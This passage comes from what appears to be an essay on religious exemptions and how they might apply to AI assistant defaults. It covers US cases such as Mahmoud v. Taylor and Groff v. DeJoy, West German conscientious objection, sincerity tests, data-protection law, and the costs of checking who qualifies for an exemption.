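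Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered in dissent that exposing a child to an idea does not coerce anyone. The board had forbidden teachers to ask pupils to change their views, and almost any lesson might conflict with some family's faith. She predicted that schools without the money to track absences or fight lawsuits would drop the books, giving a few parents a veto over what everyone else's children read. Katskee and Lupu (2026), in *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, studied the rules that Montgomery County wrote after the decision and concluded that such policies may disrupt teaching and considerably change what is taught. Uddin, in *When inclusion becomes compulsion*, reads the ruling more favorably, as a defense of pluralism that does not license anyone to erase gay people from public schools.

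Uddin is right about the order, which removed the objecting children and left the books in place for everyone else. Sotomayor worries about what schools will do to avoid the trouble of removing children. An AI tutor would reduce that trouble because it could skip a story for one child without sending her out of the room, but it would not settle whether parents have a right to have the story skipped.

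The school request differs from *Yoder* and *Mahmoud*, in which parents wanted protection from a state. Here the religious school is the institution that decides what children will learn. The right in *Mahmoud* belongs to parents, so it gives a school no authority over families who disagree with it. A mother who wants her son to study evolution is directing his upbringing as much as a father who doesn't want him to. Legal Theory Blog's *Dunman on Mahmoud v. Taylor's Unanswered Questions* (2026) lists conflicts between parents among the problems the decision leaves open, along with whether children have any right to direct their own religious lives.

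### How courts have applied *Mahmoud*

In December 2025 the federal district court in Massachusetts ruled that *Mahmoud* controlled almost all of a dispute in Lexington, where a Christian father objected to ten books at his child's kindergarten. According to Religion Clause's *Lower Court Applies Supreme Court's Classroom Religious Opt-Out Decision* (2025), the judge ordered the schools to make reasonable efforts to keep the content of those books from the child, in the classroom and elsewhere at school.

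The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), which concerned a California policy that barred public schools from telling parents, without the child's consent, that their child was living as another gender at school. In an interim ruling in March, the Court found that religious parents would probably win their challenge because the policy cut out "the primary protectors of children's best interests: their parents." It considered this a greater intrusion than the storybooks. The state could still keep the information from parents who would abuse the child. Justice Elena Kagan objected that the Court was rushing a hard question without full briefing or oral argument.

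In *Yoder*, Burger could say that no child had disagreed with the parents. The Court also sided with the parents in *Mirabelli*, even though some children plainly disagreed with them. Douglas's view has so far gained little support. Keaveney (2026), in *Supreme Court Holds Schools Likely Required to Inform Parents*, describes *Mirabelli* as a conflict between parents' right to pass on their values and transgender children's right to declare their own identities.

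Parents have had less success objecting to vaccines. The Second Circuit upheld New York's rules even after reconsidering them in light of *Mahmoud*. On December 3, 2026, the Supreme Court turned down a Maine father who wanted a religious exemption for his son (Totenberg and Hopz, *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds*, 2026). The order was brief and unsigned, two justices would have granted the father's request, and his lawsuit continues (Inquisitr, *Supreme Court denies James Childs' request for religious exemption*, 2026). The order is therefore little guide to how far *Mahmoud* extends beyond the classroom.

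### Is it enough that members can leave?

If Barbara Miller had wanted to go to high school, she would have needed protection from the Amish community, which itself needed protection from Wisconsin. Political theorists call people in that position a minority within a minority.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would mostly leave such groups alone. He sees a community as an association of people who accept its authority, and thinks they may live by illiberal rules as long as members are free to leave. In his view, state reform would impose outsiders' values on people who had chosen to live differently. Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, replied that those with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. Girls in some traditional communities get less schooling than boys and marry early, so they may be unable to use their right to leave.

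People who leave can also lose everything they have worked for. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a Hutterite colony had expelled some men after they joined another church. Hutterites hold property in common, and the Supreme Court of Canada refused the men any share of it. Kukathas maintains that people are free to leave even when they would lose a great deal. That is plausible for an adult who knew what he could lose when he joined, but a child has not agreed to anything. The Amish partly address this by delaying baptism and its duties until late adolescence, though a teenager can still choose only among the lives she knows about.

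In *Mahmoud*, the Supreme Court gave little weight to the parents' option of leaving the public schools. Parents who disliked the storybooks could have chosen private school or homeschooling, but Alito answered that Maryland compels children to attend school and that many families can't afford an alternative. A pupil at the religious school could make a stronger version of this argument, because she has no money of her own and her parents decide where she studies.

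AI gives religious communities a new way to make leaving harder. A member thinking of leaving might ask an assistant how to rent an apartment, finish a diploma or find others who have left. If the community controls the only assistant she can use, it could keep her from learning these things without forbidding her to leave.

### Does a school have convictions?

The school might say it is defending its own beliefs, whether or not its pupils share them. In *Hobby Lobby*, Alito treated the company's religious freedom as a way to protect the people who own and run it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that religious organizations exist to serve people of one faith, whereas a business usually draws its workers from many. Her distinction is useful for AI because an assistant for a church's members affects people who mostly share its creed, while one that a religious employer gives to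 all its staff usually affects people of different faiths.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can hold views of its own, which may differ from those of most of its members. The school's three board members might, for example, vote on whether the tutor should avoid the topic of evolution.

| Board member | Does evolution conflict with scripture? | Should the tutor avoid what conflicts with scripture? | Should it avoid evolution? |
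|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The school's conviction depends partly on how its board votes. If the board votes on the two principles and adopts the policy they imply, the tutor avoids evolution. That policy follows from the school's stated beliefs, but two of the three board members reject it. If the board votes directly on the policy, the tutor covers evolution.

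A religious community may still deserve some protection. Laborde thinks that associations have an interest in living by the commitments that drew people to join, and a church that could never settle its own teaching would be of little use to its members. This interest matters in the pending Colorado case. Walsh (2026) reports in *Can This Religious Preschool Exclude LGBTQ Families and Still Get State Funding?* that the state requires publicly funded preschools to sign an anti-discrimination pledge. Signing commits the preschool as an institution. But an interest that comes from the people who joined is a weak reason to bind someone who didn't. The school can reasonably insist on teaching its creed to families who want it, though its convictions add little to its case against a pupil who has come to doubt that creed.

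### When a member has a defeater

On the convergence view, the school may object to the company's default for religious reasons that most people reject, so a pupil may also object to the school's rule for reasons that most of the school rejects. If she has a defeater and the school is coercing her, she should be exempt. The school can't use Vallier's argument against the company and ignore it when a pupil objects, unless it can show that it isn't coercing her.

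That would be hard to show for the pupils, because the law makes them attend some school, their parents chose this one, and the school requires them to use its tutor. Suppose 20 of the 200 pupils plan to take an outside biology exam that covers evolution. The school is considering two tutors, one that refers questions about evolution to a teacher and one that answers as though the theory did not exist. The other 180 pupils would accept either. The 20 would prefer the first tutor to none, because they would know what they still had to study. They would prefer no tutor to the second, because it could teach them wrong answers without their noticing.

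Under Vallier's test, all 200 have sufficient reason to accept the tutor that refers questions, but only 180 have sufficient reason to accept the other. The school could choose the tutor that refers questions, or keep the other and exempt the remaining 20. Either way, the school would not have to teach evolution through the tutor.

This example assumes that pupils can speak for themselves. A six-year-old has few settled reasons about biology, and correcting her mistakes, as moderate idealization does, would not turn her into an adult, so her parents have to speak for her. Douglas cited psychologists who found that a 14-year-old's moral judgment approaches an adult's, so by high school it is hard to justify counting only the parents' reasons.

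Adults usually have more choice. A church might offer its members an assistant that answers moral questions according to church teaching. A member who thinks the church is wrong about contraception can understandably object to those answers, but nobody is coercing her, because she can ask another assistant. The church would still owe her an honest description of what its assistant does.

A church member whose church sets her AI assistant's behavior would be in a worse position if the church also owned her home, employed her husband and allowed only its own assistant on members' phones. Some ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities already expect members to use "kosher" phones that block the internet. A monk who accepts such limits as part of his vows has consented to them in a way that a woman born into a religious community may not have. If the church member would lose her home for using another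 assistant, the church would need a justification that she could accept.

### Safeguards for members

The least demanding safeguard is to tell users when the operator has restricted an answer. The school may fear that this will make pupils curious, but it doesn't require the tutor to teach anything the school rejects. A notice at the moment a pupil asks is stronger than a general notice at the start of the year, because it identifies which answer is incomplete. Notice also helps more when a person can act on it. Under the order in *Mahmoud*, parents learned about the books in advance and could then withdraw their children.

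An AI company has less power over whether members can leave. It can't stop a congregation from shunning someone, though it could forbid operators to punish users for closing an account. It could also stop operators from reading adult members' conversations, because a member who knows her elders will see her questions may never ask how to leave. Pupils are a harder case, because a school needs some way to notice a child in danger, and after *Mirabelli* parents may expect to be told what their child confides.

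Access to other systems protects an adult better than either of these measures, because she can check a restricted answer for herself. But the company can't provide that access if the community controls her phone. Protections that no operator may remove are the most reliable, because they don't depend on the community's cooperation. They have to be few, or the community would lose its freedom to run an assistant that reflects its faith.

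OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution contain some of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users that a topic is off limits | In some examples, but users may not learn of a changed viewpoint | Required, though without a reason |
| Freedom to leave the service | Not required of operators | Not required of operators |
| Access to other systems | Not required of operators | Not required of operators |
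| Help when someone's life is in danger | Required | Required |
| No deception that harms the user | A default that operators can override, within usage policies | Required |

Anthropic's rules give the school less room to mislead its pupils than OpenAI's do. Anthropic's constitution lets an operator narrow what Claude will discuss, but not turn Claude against its users. A tutor built on Claude could refer a pupil who asks about evolution to her teacher, but it should not give her a false account of biology that she would take for the whole truth. It could also explain the school's teaching on creation, labeled as such, since that would deceive nobody.

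The school's ban on discussing sexuality creates a more serious danger. Suppose a pupil writes that a teacher has been touching her and asks whether this is normal. If the tutor applied the ban to her question, it would send her back to the school's own staff. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm should override the ban if the abuse is continuing, but it may not cover abuse that ended last year. Companies could close this gap by requiring every tutor for children to recognize such questions and give the pupil a contact outside the school. Parents who don't want the school to teach about sex have as much reason as anyone to accept that requirement.

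## How is it decided who qualifies, and what does that cost?

An AI company that exempted only some users or operators would need a way to tell which ones qualified, and that procedure might be a greater burden than the exemption itself. For example, if the company let only religious schools keep a topic out of its tutor, it would have to find out which schools were religious. OpenAI avoids that work by letting any operator restrict topics.

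A Sabbath exemption would create four burdens at the shop whose staff take turns working on Saturdays. The manager has to spend time checking whether an employee really keeps the Sabbath. Even if he believes her at once, he has to redraw the rota and find someone to cover her shifts. If another employee falsely claims to keep the Sabbath so that he can go fishing, his colleagues work his Saturdays for no good reason. And the honest employee has to explain her faith to the manager, who sets her wages.

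American employment law limits when an employer can refuse to bear the second cost. Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian, delivered mail in rural Pennsylvania and would not work on Sundays. The Postal Service disciplined him for the shifts he missed, and he resigned in 2019. Many lower courts had excused employers from any accommodation that imposed more than a trivial cost. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employer must show "substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business". Extra work for colleagues counts only if it affects the business, and their dislike of a religion does not count. The ruling does not address how to judge whether someone is sincere, because nobody disputed that Groff was.

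### Testing sincerity without judging truth

American courts may ask whether a claimant sincerely holds a belief, but not whether the belief is true. The Supreme Court set this rule in *United States v. Ballard* (1944), a mail-fraud case against leaders of the "I AM" movement, who had claimed they could heal the sick. "Men may believe what they cannot prove," Justice Douglas wrote, so a jury could decide only whether the defendants honestly held their beliefs. Justice Robert Jackson doubted in dissent that anyone could separate the two questions, because jurors who find a belief incredible will struggle to accept that somebody holds it.

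Under the doctrine Chapman describes in *Adjudicating Religious Sincerity*, a claimant must be sincere, but officials may not evaluate whether his belief is accurate or even plausible. Some scholars have objected even to the sincerity test, because they think it draws officials too deeply into religious questions.

Courts also protect beliefs that other members of the same faith reject. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, quit his job when his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets. A fellow Witness at the plant saw nothing wrong with the work. The Supreme Court ruled for Thomas anyway and wrote that religious beliefs need not be "acceptable, logical, consistent, or comprehensible to others". This standard is more generous than Vallier's requirement of an intelligible reason. A judge who applied that requirement would have to study the believer's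 premises, which is close to what *Ballard* forbids.

Leiter's concern that courts could not check sincerity applies most strongly to private convictions. A Sikh can point to scripture, ritual and other Sikhs as evidence, while a person with a private conviction may have only his word. But *Thomas* shows that fellow believers may also testify against a religious claimant, which makes his advantage smaller than it looks.

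Kara Loewentheil, a legal scholar, thinks judges are well placed to assess whether a religious claim is sincere. According to Columbia Law School's *Sincerity in Religious Exemption Law* (2015), she noted that they already weigh timing and consistency when someone objects to war or says that an illegal drug is a sacrament. Loewentheil and Platt later defended the practice in *In Defense of the Sincerity Test*, published in a collection that Vallier edited. In one drug case, a couple said they worshipped marijuana as a deity. The court found that they did not believe this, partly because they had hurriedly inducted a courier into their church so that he could move a load of the drug. It did not decide whether anyone could hold such a belief.

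*Religious Exemptions and the Vocational Dimension of Work* mentions that case as an exception, because courts rarely examine a belief more than briefly. Loewentheil wants them to examine beliefs more closely. She notes that in *Hobby Lobby*, judges might have discovered that the company's retirement plan held funds invested in makers of the contraceptives its owners objected to. But the owners may not have known what the funds held, and people often fall short of what they sincerely believe. She admits that a consistency standard is hard to apply to new converts and believers who backslide.

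The test may also reward people who present themselves well. *Religion as Disobedience* (2023) found that claimants without a lawyer were almost 800 percent more likely to be found insincere than those with one. Some of them probably had no lawyer because their claims were weaker. But a lawyer also knows which inconsistencies to explain, unlike a prisoner writing his own brief. The article concludes that courts should take sincerity more seriously, because false claims damage the credibility of true believers. Courts may be moving in the opposite direction. Wang (2025) argues in *Sacred Thoughts, Secular Harms* that recent Supreme Court rulings on free thought weaken the sincerity test along with other limits on exemptions.

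### How West Germany stopped questioning objectors

Armies have had to judge conscience on a larger scale than any court. West Germany's constitution of 1949 let men refuse armed service on grounds of conscience, and for decades a conscript who did so had to convince an examination board. According to *Conscientious Objection in the Federal Republic of Germany* (Kuhlmann and Lippert, 1990), he could cite religious or secular convictions, but not political opinions alone or an objection to one particular war or weapon. The share of applicants who succeeded fell from 90 percent in 1963 to less than half in 1970. Those figures can't show whether applicants had become less honest or the boards stricter.

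The boards also fell behind. By the start of 1984, about 101,000 applications were waiting for a final decision, according to a federal government report to parliament (Bundesregierung, 1985). The delay encouraged false claims, because a man could apply, finish his studies while he waited, and perhaps reach the age limit of 28 without serving.

In 1977 the government tried accepting a written declaration, known as "objection by postcard". Applications jumped to almost 70,000 that year. The procedure lasted four and a half months, and in April 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the state could not recognize objectors without some assurance that their consciences were really at stake. The court allowed the state to drop the hearings if it made civilian service noticeably longer.

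Parliament took up that suggestion in a law that came into force on January 1, 1984. Most objectors now sent in a life history, a personal statement of their reasons and a police certificate, and nobody questioned them in person. In return, they had to do 20 months of civilian service, mostly in nursing and welfare work, instead of 16, while military service lasted 15 months. The reasoning is in the bill behind the law, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung des Rechts der Kriegsdienstverweigerung und des Zivildienstes* (1982). Its sponsors expected the longer term to make each man examine whether his reasons were weighty enough. A rival bill used the same idea but made civilian service only four months longer than military service.

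The bill's sponsors recognized two cases in which choosing a longer term of civilian service would prove little or nothing about a man's seriousness. A man who had already served as a soldier could count that time toward his civilian service, so the longer term would be little burden to him, and he still had to appear before a board. In wartime both kinds of service would last indefinitely, so the bill brought back hearings for everyone.

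Once the law took effect, officials almost stopped rejecting applicants. The West German government counted 41,483 objectors recognized under the written procedure between January 1984 and June 1985. The office turned down 90 because their reasons did not concern conscience and referred 16 to a board because it doubted their honesty. Eleven of the 16 had recently shown a special interest in joining the army. Another 1,657 failed because their applications were incomplete, and most of them had sent none of the required documents.

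| Year | Applications | What most objectors faced |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 69,969 | A simple declaration for part of the year |
| 1978 | 39,698 | A hearing before a board |
| 1983 | 68,334 | A hearing, with longer service about to begin |
| 1984 | 43,875 | A written application and 20 months of service |
| 1989 | 77,342 | A written application and 20 months of service |

Much of the drop in 1984 was due to timing, so it doesn't prove that longer service deterred impostors. Many men had applied before July 1983 to keep the shorter term, and some parents had filed applications for their infant sons. By 1989 applications had passed the 1977 peak. Either the extra months deterred few people, or the number of sincere objectors had grown a great deal. The arms race and the peace movement make the second explanation plausible, but the figures are not enough to tell which is correct.

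The method also took time from honest objectors. If all 41,483 served the four additional months, they gave up nearly 14,000 years in total, whereas a board would have taken a few hours from each man. The bill's estimated cost to the federal budget was 122 million marks a year. Critics also objected on constitutional grounds. The relevant article, reproduced in *Kriegsdienstverweigerung und Zivildienst* (Bernhard, 2016), bars alternative service from lasting longer than military service. The Constitutional Court nevertheless upheld the law in April 1985. The law's defenders could point out that soldiers also had reserve training and longer working hours.

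Requiring longer service tests how strongly a man prefers not to be a soldier, but he may have reasons other than conscience. Someone who wanted to live near his girlfriend might accept serving five months longer than a soldier, while a pacifist with a family to support might not be able to. The hearings at least tried to find out why a man objected, though by asking him to display his conscience to strangers.

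### German applications in 2025 and 2026

Germany suspended conscription in 2011, and service was still voluntary in late 2026. A new military service law took effect on January 1, 2026, and many young men expect the draft to return. Applications for recognition as an objector rose to 16,869 between January and October 2026, according to *Kriegsdienstverweigerung* (2026), a report in the Berlin newspaper taz. The federal office that decides them received 3,879 in all of 2025 and 2,249 in 2024. *Germany sees surge in conscientious objectors amid new conscription law* (Schad, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for 2025, 3,867.

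The Bundesregierung's *Kriegsdienstverweigerung im Jahr 2025* (2026), an answer to questions from members of parliament, gives a larger number for 2025, with 7,691 applications reaching the armed forces. The armed forces forward only applications that are complete and haven't been withdrawn, which probably explains much of the difference.

By law, applicants must prove that armed service would put their conscience in an impossible position, as Legal Tribune Online's *2.656 Anträge schon im ersten Quartal* (2026) explains. This burden of proof is the reverse of Vallier's presumption against coercion. In practice, the office seldom disputes anyone's reasons. In 2025, it rejected three applications on their substance and 816 as inadmissible. Its staff cost €549,513, about €142 per application received.

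The deterrent of 1984 is currently absent. *Steiler Anstieg bei Zahl der Kriegsdienstverweigerer* (2026) describes young people putting their refusal on record while conscription remains suspended. A man who does so now has no civilian service to perform, so a false claim requires little more than paperwork. The new applicants may still be sincere, because a pacifist also has more reason to apply when a draft seems likely. As of April, 233 recognized objectors had withdrawn their refusal in 2026.

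### What follows from allowing individual exceptions

Officials can decide each request individually instead of applying a fixed test, but in the United States this makes it harder to refuse believers. Philadelphia stopped working with Catholic Social Services, a foster care agency, because the agency would not certify same-sex couples as foster parents. The city's standard contract banned such discrimination but let an official grant exceptions "in his/her sole discretion". In *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the agency, holding that a government with a system of individual exceptions must extend it to cases of religious hardship unless it has a compelling reason not to.

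The Philadelphia official in *Fulton* had never granted an exception. Laycock and Berg (2021), in *Protecting Free Exercise under Smith and after Smith*, explain that this made no difference because the power to choose which reasons deserve sympathy is enough to allow discrimination against religious ones. They also note that a city can avoid the ruling by removing that discretion, so *Fulton* may lead cautious officials to offer everyone fewer exceptions.

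Laycock and Berg give an example of the harm a slow decision can do. Mary Stinemetz, a Jehovah's Witness in Kansas, needed a liver transplant without a blood transfusion. A hospital in Omaha offered one at a lower price than a transplant in Kansas. But Kansas's Medicaid program would not pay for care that far from the state's border, and officials who could have made an exception refused. She won in court after two years of hearings and appeals. By then she was too ill for a transplant, and she died the next year.

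### A setting is cheap to change but not to test

An employer may have to rearrange shifts to grant a religious exemption, but an AI company could store an instruction to leave out interest-bearing loans once and apply it to a million users. The company would spend more on finding out how the instruction affects the rest of the assistant's behavior. A model told to leave out these loans might also stop warning people about late fees, and nobody would know until someone tested it.

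Testing grows quickly when users can combine settings. Ten on-off settings give 1,024 combinations, so if the company tried 1,000 conversations with each, it would need more than a million. Software engineers often reduce such work by testing pairs of settings, since many faults involve only one or two. Ten settings form 45 pairs, each with four possible states, which makes 180 cases.

Each trial assigns a value to all ten settings, so it covers many of these cases at once. Six well-chosen combinations cover all 180, which reduces the number of conversations needed from a million to 6,000.

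Pairwise testing can miss a fault that appears only when three settings are combined. Suppose the adult Jehovah's Witness has told the assistant to leave out transfusion, keep its answers short and not repeat warnings. With any two of these instructions, it still mentions the danger of heavy bleeding when he asks about his operation, but with all three it might leave that out. Ten settings have 960 three-way cases, so a company would probably test pairs in general and larger combinations only when they involve medicine or children.

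Under *Groff*, an employer has to measure the cost of an accommodation against its own business. The ruling does not cover a company's customers, but by the same standard, 6,000 test conversations are a trivial expense for a company the size of OpenAI and might not be for the small team behind a prayer app. Either would also have to repeat the tests for each new model.

### How could a company learn a user's religion?

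If the company restricted a setting to believers, it could ask users to declare their faith, demand proof that they belong to a religious community, or infer their religion from their conversations.

| Method | Whom it gets wrong | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | People who lie | The faith of each person who applies |
| Proof of membership | Converts, dissenters and believers without a congregation | A name, a faith and a congregation |
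| Inference | Students, relatives and the merely curious | A guess about everyone, including people who never applied |

Self-declaration is the least intrusive method, but lying in a chat takes no effort. West Germany's 1977 rule letting conscripts declare a conscientious objection by postcard had a similar weakness. Proof of membership is harder to fake, but it gives congregations power over their members. A woman who quarreled with her elders might lose her AI settings as well as her friends. It would also have failed Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness who refused to make weapons, if the company had asked his fellow Witness what their faith required, because that coworker considered the work acceptable.

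Inferring users' religion spares them from filling in a form, but when a faith is small, most of the people flagged as members can be outsiders. Suppose that 2 percent of 10,000 users belong to a faith, and that software classifies 95 percent of members and 95 percent of everyone else correctly. It would flag 190 of the 200 members and 490 of the other 9,800 users. Only 28 percent of the people it flagged would belong to the faith. A student writing an essay on Ramadan could be misclassified as Muslim, and her assistant could stop mentioning interest-bearing loans as a result.

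European law makes all three methods risky for a company. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organizations to process data that reveal religious beliefs unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A user can give that consent when applying for an exemption, but hasn't given it if the company silently guesses their faith. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection also covers sensitive facts that others can deduce. The case concerned a Lithuanian rule that made officials publish their partners' names, which could reveal the officials' sexual orientation. The EU's AI Act also bans systems that infer a person's religion from biometric data, such as a face.

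The GDPR lets a church keep records of its members but not share them with outsiders unless the members consent, so an AI company could not get the membership roll just by asking the church. California also classes religious beliefs as sensitive information, and residents can limit how businesses use it.

These laws reduce the danger of keeping such records but can't remove it, because thieves may steal the data or a later government may demand it. Kuhlmann and Lippert recall that the Nazi regime sent Jehovah's Witnesses to concentration camps because they refused to fight. A list of people who decline blood, interest or military work is also a list of religious minorities, so it is safest for a company not to make one.

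### When is a check worth its cost?

Whether checking claims is worthwhile depends partly on how much harm each false claim would do if granted. Suppose 100 users apply for an exemption and 20 of the claims are false. Each check places a burden of 5 units on the company and 4 on each honest claimant, in time and lost privacy. Checking everyone places 500 units on the company and 320 on the 80 honest users, or 820 in all. If each false grant would do 50 units of harm, checking prevents 1,000 units and is worthwhile. If each would do only 10, checking prevents 200 units, which is 620 less than the burden it creates.

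In general, let *f* be the share of claims that are false, *h* the harm from each false grant, *v* the cost of a check and *b* the burden on an honest claimant. The company should check only if

*f* · *h* > *v* + (1 − *f*) · *b*.

In the example, the right side is 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 8.2 per claim. The left side is 10 when *h* is 50 and 2 when *h* is 10, and checking breaks even when *h* is 41. The harm *h* can include the cost of running the exception for an impostor. The company pays that cost for honest users whether or not it checks, so their share does not affect the decision to check.

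This assumes that checks are perfect. If they caught only 70 percent of the impostors, they would prevent 700 units of harm in the first case instead of 1,000, less than the 820 they impose. Wrongly refusing honest claimants would make the result worse.

The German method replaces the check with a burden that everyone has to accept. If that burden deterred all 20 impostors, only the 80 honest users would bear it, and the company would save its 500 units. The total would be lower than with checks as long as the burden stayed below 10.25 units per person. At 8 units per person, the total would be 640, but the honest users would bear all of it, and each would bear twice the burden of a check. A company could impose a similar burden with a waiting period or a fee, though a fee would mainly keep out the poor.

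The share of claims that are false, *f*, is the hardest number to find. West Germany rejected 0.2 percent of applications because of the applicants' reasons, but the office hardly examined those reasons, so one can infer almost nothing from that figure about how many were false. The share also depends on the procedure, because people lie more readily when they expect nobody to check. A company could learn more by examining a small random sample of claims before deciding whether to examine them all.

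### Access by application

AI companies already exempt some customers from restrictions that apply to everyone else. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos instead.

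The checking rule suggests why this makes sense for Mythos. An impostor might use the model to attack a hospital's computers, and the harm could be so great that even a small share of false claims would justify an expensive check. The burden on honest applicants is modest, because a laboratory can use registrations and published work to prove what it does. By contrast, a Muslim who wants financial advice that avoids loans would have to reveal something more personal, and a false claim by someone else would harm almost nobody.

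*Fulton* doesn't bind private companies like Anthropic. If it did, Anthropic might have to consider religious hardship as well, depending on how much discretion its staff have over applications. Even then, permission for security researchers to study attacks would be a poor precedent for the user who wants tracts against a religious group. But a church that runs a biomedical laboratory should be able to apply for Mythos on the same terms as any other laboratory.

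Sincerity also matters less for the tracts than for Mythos. A genuine security researcher uses the model to protect people, so finding out who is genuine prevents most of the harm. But a man who sincerely believes he must denounce his neighbors can hurt them as much as one who only pretends to believe it. If 100 people asked for such tracts, each doing 50 units of harm, a perfect check that removed 20 impostors would still leave 4,000 of the 5,000 units. The father who wants to hear nothing about transfusion for his child is probably sincere too, but that does not make the operation safer.

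## Why exempt some users instead of giving everyone the choice?

If every user can turn a default off, the company doesn't have to check who is sincere. Exemptions also face a dilemma that Brian Barry set out in *Culture and Equality* (2001), and it would remain even if checking took no effort.

### Barry's dilemma

Barry argued that a rule should bind everyone if the reasons for it are strong enough, and should otherwise be dropped. One of his examples was animal slaughter, where, as Patten explains, he saw two coherent policies. The state can let each person weigh the wish to eat meat against the suffering of animals, or citizens can decide together that some methods are too cruel and ban them for everyone. The animal presumably suffers as much whatever the butcher believes, and Barry could make no sense of banning a method and then letting religious butchers use it.

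The dilemma comes from two complaints about fairness. The first is that an exemption favors people with a religious objection over people who dislike the rule for other reasons. The second is that it lets believers pass on burdens they should bear themselves, much as someone with expensive tastes should pay for his own champagne. In Barry's view, a helmet law leaves a Sikh with the same opportunity to ride a motorcycle as anyone else, and he can decide whether to take it.

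A blog post, *Singh, Sikhs, and turban exemptions*, replies that many sensible rules already contain exemptions. A city sets a speed limit that suits commuters and lets ambulances exceed it. Nobody would raise the limit by 2 km/h for all drivers to account for ambulances. Similarly, most builders object to hard hats only because they are hot and uncomfortable, while a Sikh has a much stronger reason not to wear one. One reader commented that ambulances speed for other people's benefit. Another asked why a workers' compensation fund should pay for an injury that a hard hat would have prevented. The second comment is a good reason to make exempt workers bear some of the risk, but it doesn't show that the rule must be the same for everyone.

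### Patten's reply

In *The Normative Logic of Religious Liberty*, Patten defends some exemptions but doesn't claim that every burden on religion calls for one. Patten argues that the state needs an especially good reason to deny someone a fair opportunity to live by her religious commitments. She has a fair opportunity if she can pursue her aims as far as other people's reasonable claims allow. If a better applicant gets a job she wanted in a fair contest, she has had that opportunity, no matter how much her faith made her want the job.

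Patten agrees with Barry that people should adjust their aims where a standard of fair shares or fair competition settles the matter. But some conflicts have no such standard, so the state has to balance the competing claims. Alberta used to let Hutterites, who believe it is a sin to consent to being photographed, hold driver's licenses without a photograph, but it ended the exemption. Most drivers lose nothing important by being photographed, so even a small gain in security justifies the rule for them. That gain may not justify making Hutterites choose between driving and doing something they believe is a sin.

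Patten reaches a similar conclusion about rules that protect people from themselves. Such a rule restricts someone for her own good rather than because of anyone else's claim, so in his terms it denies her a fair opportunity. A serious enough danger can still justify the rule, but a danger that justifies keeping a drug from a recreational user may not justify keeping it from someone who takes it in worship.

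The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) shows how exempting only some people can work. A church with about 130 American members took communion by drinking hoasca, a tea from the Amazon that contains the banned hallucinogen DMT. Customs inspectors seized a shipment and threatened to prosecute. The government conceded that the members were sincere and that the ban burdened their worship, but argued that it had to protect their health, keep the tea from recreational users and comply with a United Nations treaty.

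The trial judge found the evidence on health and recreational use evenly balanced. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act required the government to prove its case, so a tie meant it lost. The government also argued that the drug laws could not work with exceptions. Chief Justice John Roberts compared this to the old bureaucratic reply that making an exception for one person means making one for everybody. He pointed out that Native Americans had been exempt from the peyote ban for 35 years, and nobody had shown that this weakened the ban for others. The Court let the church use its tea, which contains DMT, while the case continued, and DMT remained illegal for everyone else.

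Barry could answer that if the government can't prove the tea is dangerous, it should legalize it for everyone. But the evidence concerned one church's ceremonies. A general ban also covers people who might take DMT often, alone or with other drugs, so the government can have good reasons to apply the ban to them but weak reasons to apply it to the church.

### When an exemption does better than a choice for all

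Patten puts no numbers on burdens, but invented ones help to compare the policies. Suppose 100 people ride motorcycles, and two of them are Sikhs who wear turbans. A helmet gives each rider 5 units of safety. The burden of wearing it is 1 unit of discomfort for each of the other 98 riders and 20 units for each Sikh, because he breaks a religious duty.

| Policy | Who wears a helmet | Total benefit |
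|---|---|---|
| A law for everyone | All 100 | 362 |
| A law with an exemption | The 98 | 392 |
| No law, and riders choose well | The 98 | 392 |
| No law, and 30 riders choose badly | 68 of the 98 | 272 |

Exempting Sikhs from the helmet law does more good than applying it to everyone, so Barry is wrong to think that a good rule must bind everybody. But repealing the law lets every rider choose, and if they choose well, this does as much good as the exemption. Sikhs also don't have to prove anything. The exemption is better only if some riders would choose badly. So when a rule protects people only from themselves, the case for exempting a few instead of letting everyone choose depends on paternalism, the view that one may restrict people for their own good.

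Cost or complexity can be another reason to prefer an exemption. Patten discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt to let any conscript choose between combat and a longer period of noncombat service. Pacifists would then need no special treatment. Patten thinks that if legislators rejected the plan as too complicated or expensive, religious objectors could still have a claim to an exemption.

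Israel's Supreme Court faced a smaller version of this problem in 1994. During the first Gulf War, the state had given ultra-Orthodox men free gas masks that fit over a beard, which cost more than twice as much as ordinary masks. Akiva Nof, who had no religious reason for his beard, asked for one too, and the court ruled in his favor. Each extra mask cost the state money, but an AI company that has built a setting for some users can usually offer it to the rest for very little. Barry's dilemma is therefore harder to escape for AI defaults than for most laws.

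Whether a company should offer the setting to everyone depends on what the default is for.

| Purpose of the default | Example | Danger if anyone can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Taste and style | A friendly tone | Little or none |
| Protecting the user | Recommending a transfusion | Some users may harm themselves |
| Protecting others | Refusing to write tracts against a group | Some users may harm other people |

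Some defaults have more than one purpose. A recommendation to vaccinate, for example, protects both the user's child and the neighbors' children.

### Taste and style

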